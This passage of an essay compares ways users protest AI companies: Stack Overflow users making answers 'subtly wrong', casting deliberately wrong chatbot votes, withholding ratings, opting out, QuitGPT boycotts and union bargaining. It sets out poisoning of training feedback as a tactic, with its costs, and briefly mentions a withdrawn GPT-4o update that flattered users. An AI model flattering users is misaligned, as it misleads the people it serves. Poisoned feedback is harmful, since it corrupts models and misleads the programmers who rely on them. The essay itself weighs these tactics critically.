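The closest precedent with a known outcome took place on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. In May 2024 the site, which had banned AI-written answers for years, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Some users deleted their old answers so that OpenAI couldn't train on them. According to *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, an article by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, others tried to add deliberate errors. One user said that replacing posts with protest messages wasn't enough, and urged people to make their answers "subtly wrong" instead.

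Stack Overflow banned users for deleting their answers in protest at its partnership with OpenAI, and the partnership went ahead (Werdmuller, 2024, *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*). The users had little legal power to stop it. They owned the copyright in their posts, but by joining the site they had given it a permanent and irrevocable licence to use them. The site's rules also prevented them from deleting questions that had accepted answers and many upvotes. Reddit, which also made a deal with OpenAI, lets users delete their posts.

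The protesters got publicity, but it came from the deletions and the bans, which everyone could see. A subtly wrong answer would have brought no publicity unless somebody noticed the error, and programmers could have copied it into their work before then. Wrong votes on a chatbot also bring no publicity unless somebody notices them, though they are much less likely to mislead any particular person.

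Stack Overflow can restore a spoiled answer because it keeps earlier versions of its posts, but a chatbot company has no honest version of a wrong vote to restore. The company could, however, discard the vote more easily than Stack Overflow could discard its best answers. Werdmuller thought the greater danger to Stack Overflow was losing its most motivated contributors.

### Other ways to protest

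| Protest | Who notices | Cost to the protester | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong votes | Probably nobody, unless the protesters announce it | 25 minutes a day for 50 votes, and perhaps the account | None from a live chatbot |
| Giving no ratings | Nobody | None | None |
| Opting out of training | The company | A minute or two | Usually keeps a person's ordinary chats out of training |
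| Leaving the service | The company, and the press if many people leave | Loss of the chatbot, or the trouble of switching | Lost subscriptions, but no proven change in policy |
| Public criticism | Everybody | Time, and sometimes a job or reputation | Some success, usually alongside other pressure |

Withholding ratings is an honest form of protest, and it does less damage than giving false ones. If a tenth of a company's raters stop, the company loses a tenth of its rating data, compared with the equivalent of 36% if they cast wrong votes instead. But withholding ratings works only for people who would otherwise give them. Most users rarely rate answers, so their refusal would change little.

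Opting out of training covers far more data than false feedback does, because it applies to every ordinary conversation. It conflicts with giving false ratings, since at several companies a rating overrides the opt-out. Its main limitation is that it hardly affects a company with billions of conversations if few people take part.

Leaving is the form of protest with the best recent evidence. The QuitGPT campaign asked people to stop using ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Donald Trump. It grew quickly in early 2026 during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports the campaign's claim that 2.5 million people had taken some action and 1.5 million of them had cancelled paid subscriptions. Anthropic's Claude app rose to first place in Apple's App Store, from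 131st at the end of January.

If all 1.5 million had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, or nearly 3% of its 2025 revenue. Each would have cost it $240 a year, less whatever it saved by not answering their questions. By comparison, a user who asks 50 extra questions a day to give deliberately wrong feedback costs the company about $36.50 a year and spends about 150 hours a year doing it.

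Even so, the boycott didn't stop OpenAI's revenue from growing. The MediaPost writer cancelled her subscription and compared doing so to sending the chief executive a cranky letter. Outsiders can't check the campaign's figures, which also don't show how many people later came back. Closing a free account may not hurt the company at all.

Many of those who quit evidently moved to Claude, which makes sense for somebody who objects only to OpenAI. Vincent and Li's paper treats switching as a form of leverage, and cites research in which a fifth of a service's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of its best possible performance. For somebody who opposes the whole industry, switching only moves the money and data to another AI company.

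Public criticism is the easiest form of protest to see, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days amid loud complaints from users, but the company was also monitoring the model itself.

The clearest successes combined criticism with organised bargaining. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, with AI as a central issue. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports that their agreement prevents studios from using AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that journalists' unions have also won terms on AI through public campaigns and, in some cases, strikes. One such campaign, at Politico, was called "Journalists, Not Robots".

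These workers had an employer who needed them and a union that could call off the strike in return for a deal. Chatbot users don't have a union yet, and casting wrong votes alone and in secret wouldn't help them build one, because they couldn't find each other or show how many they are.
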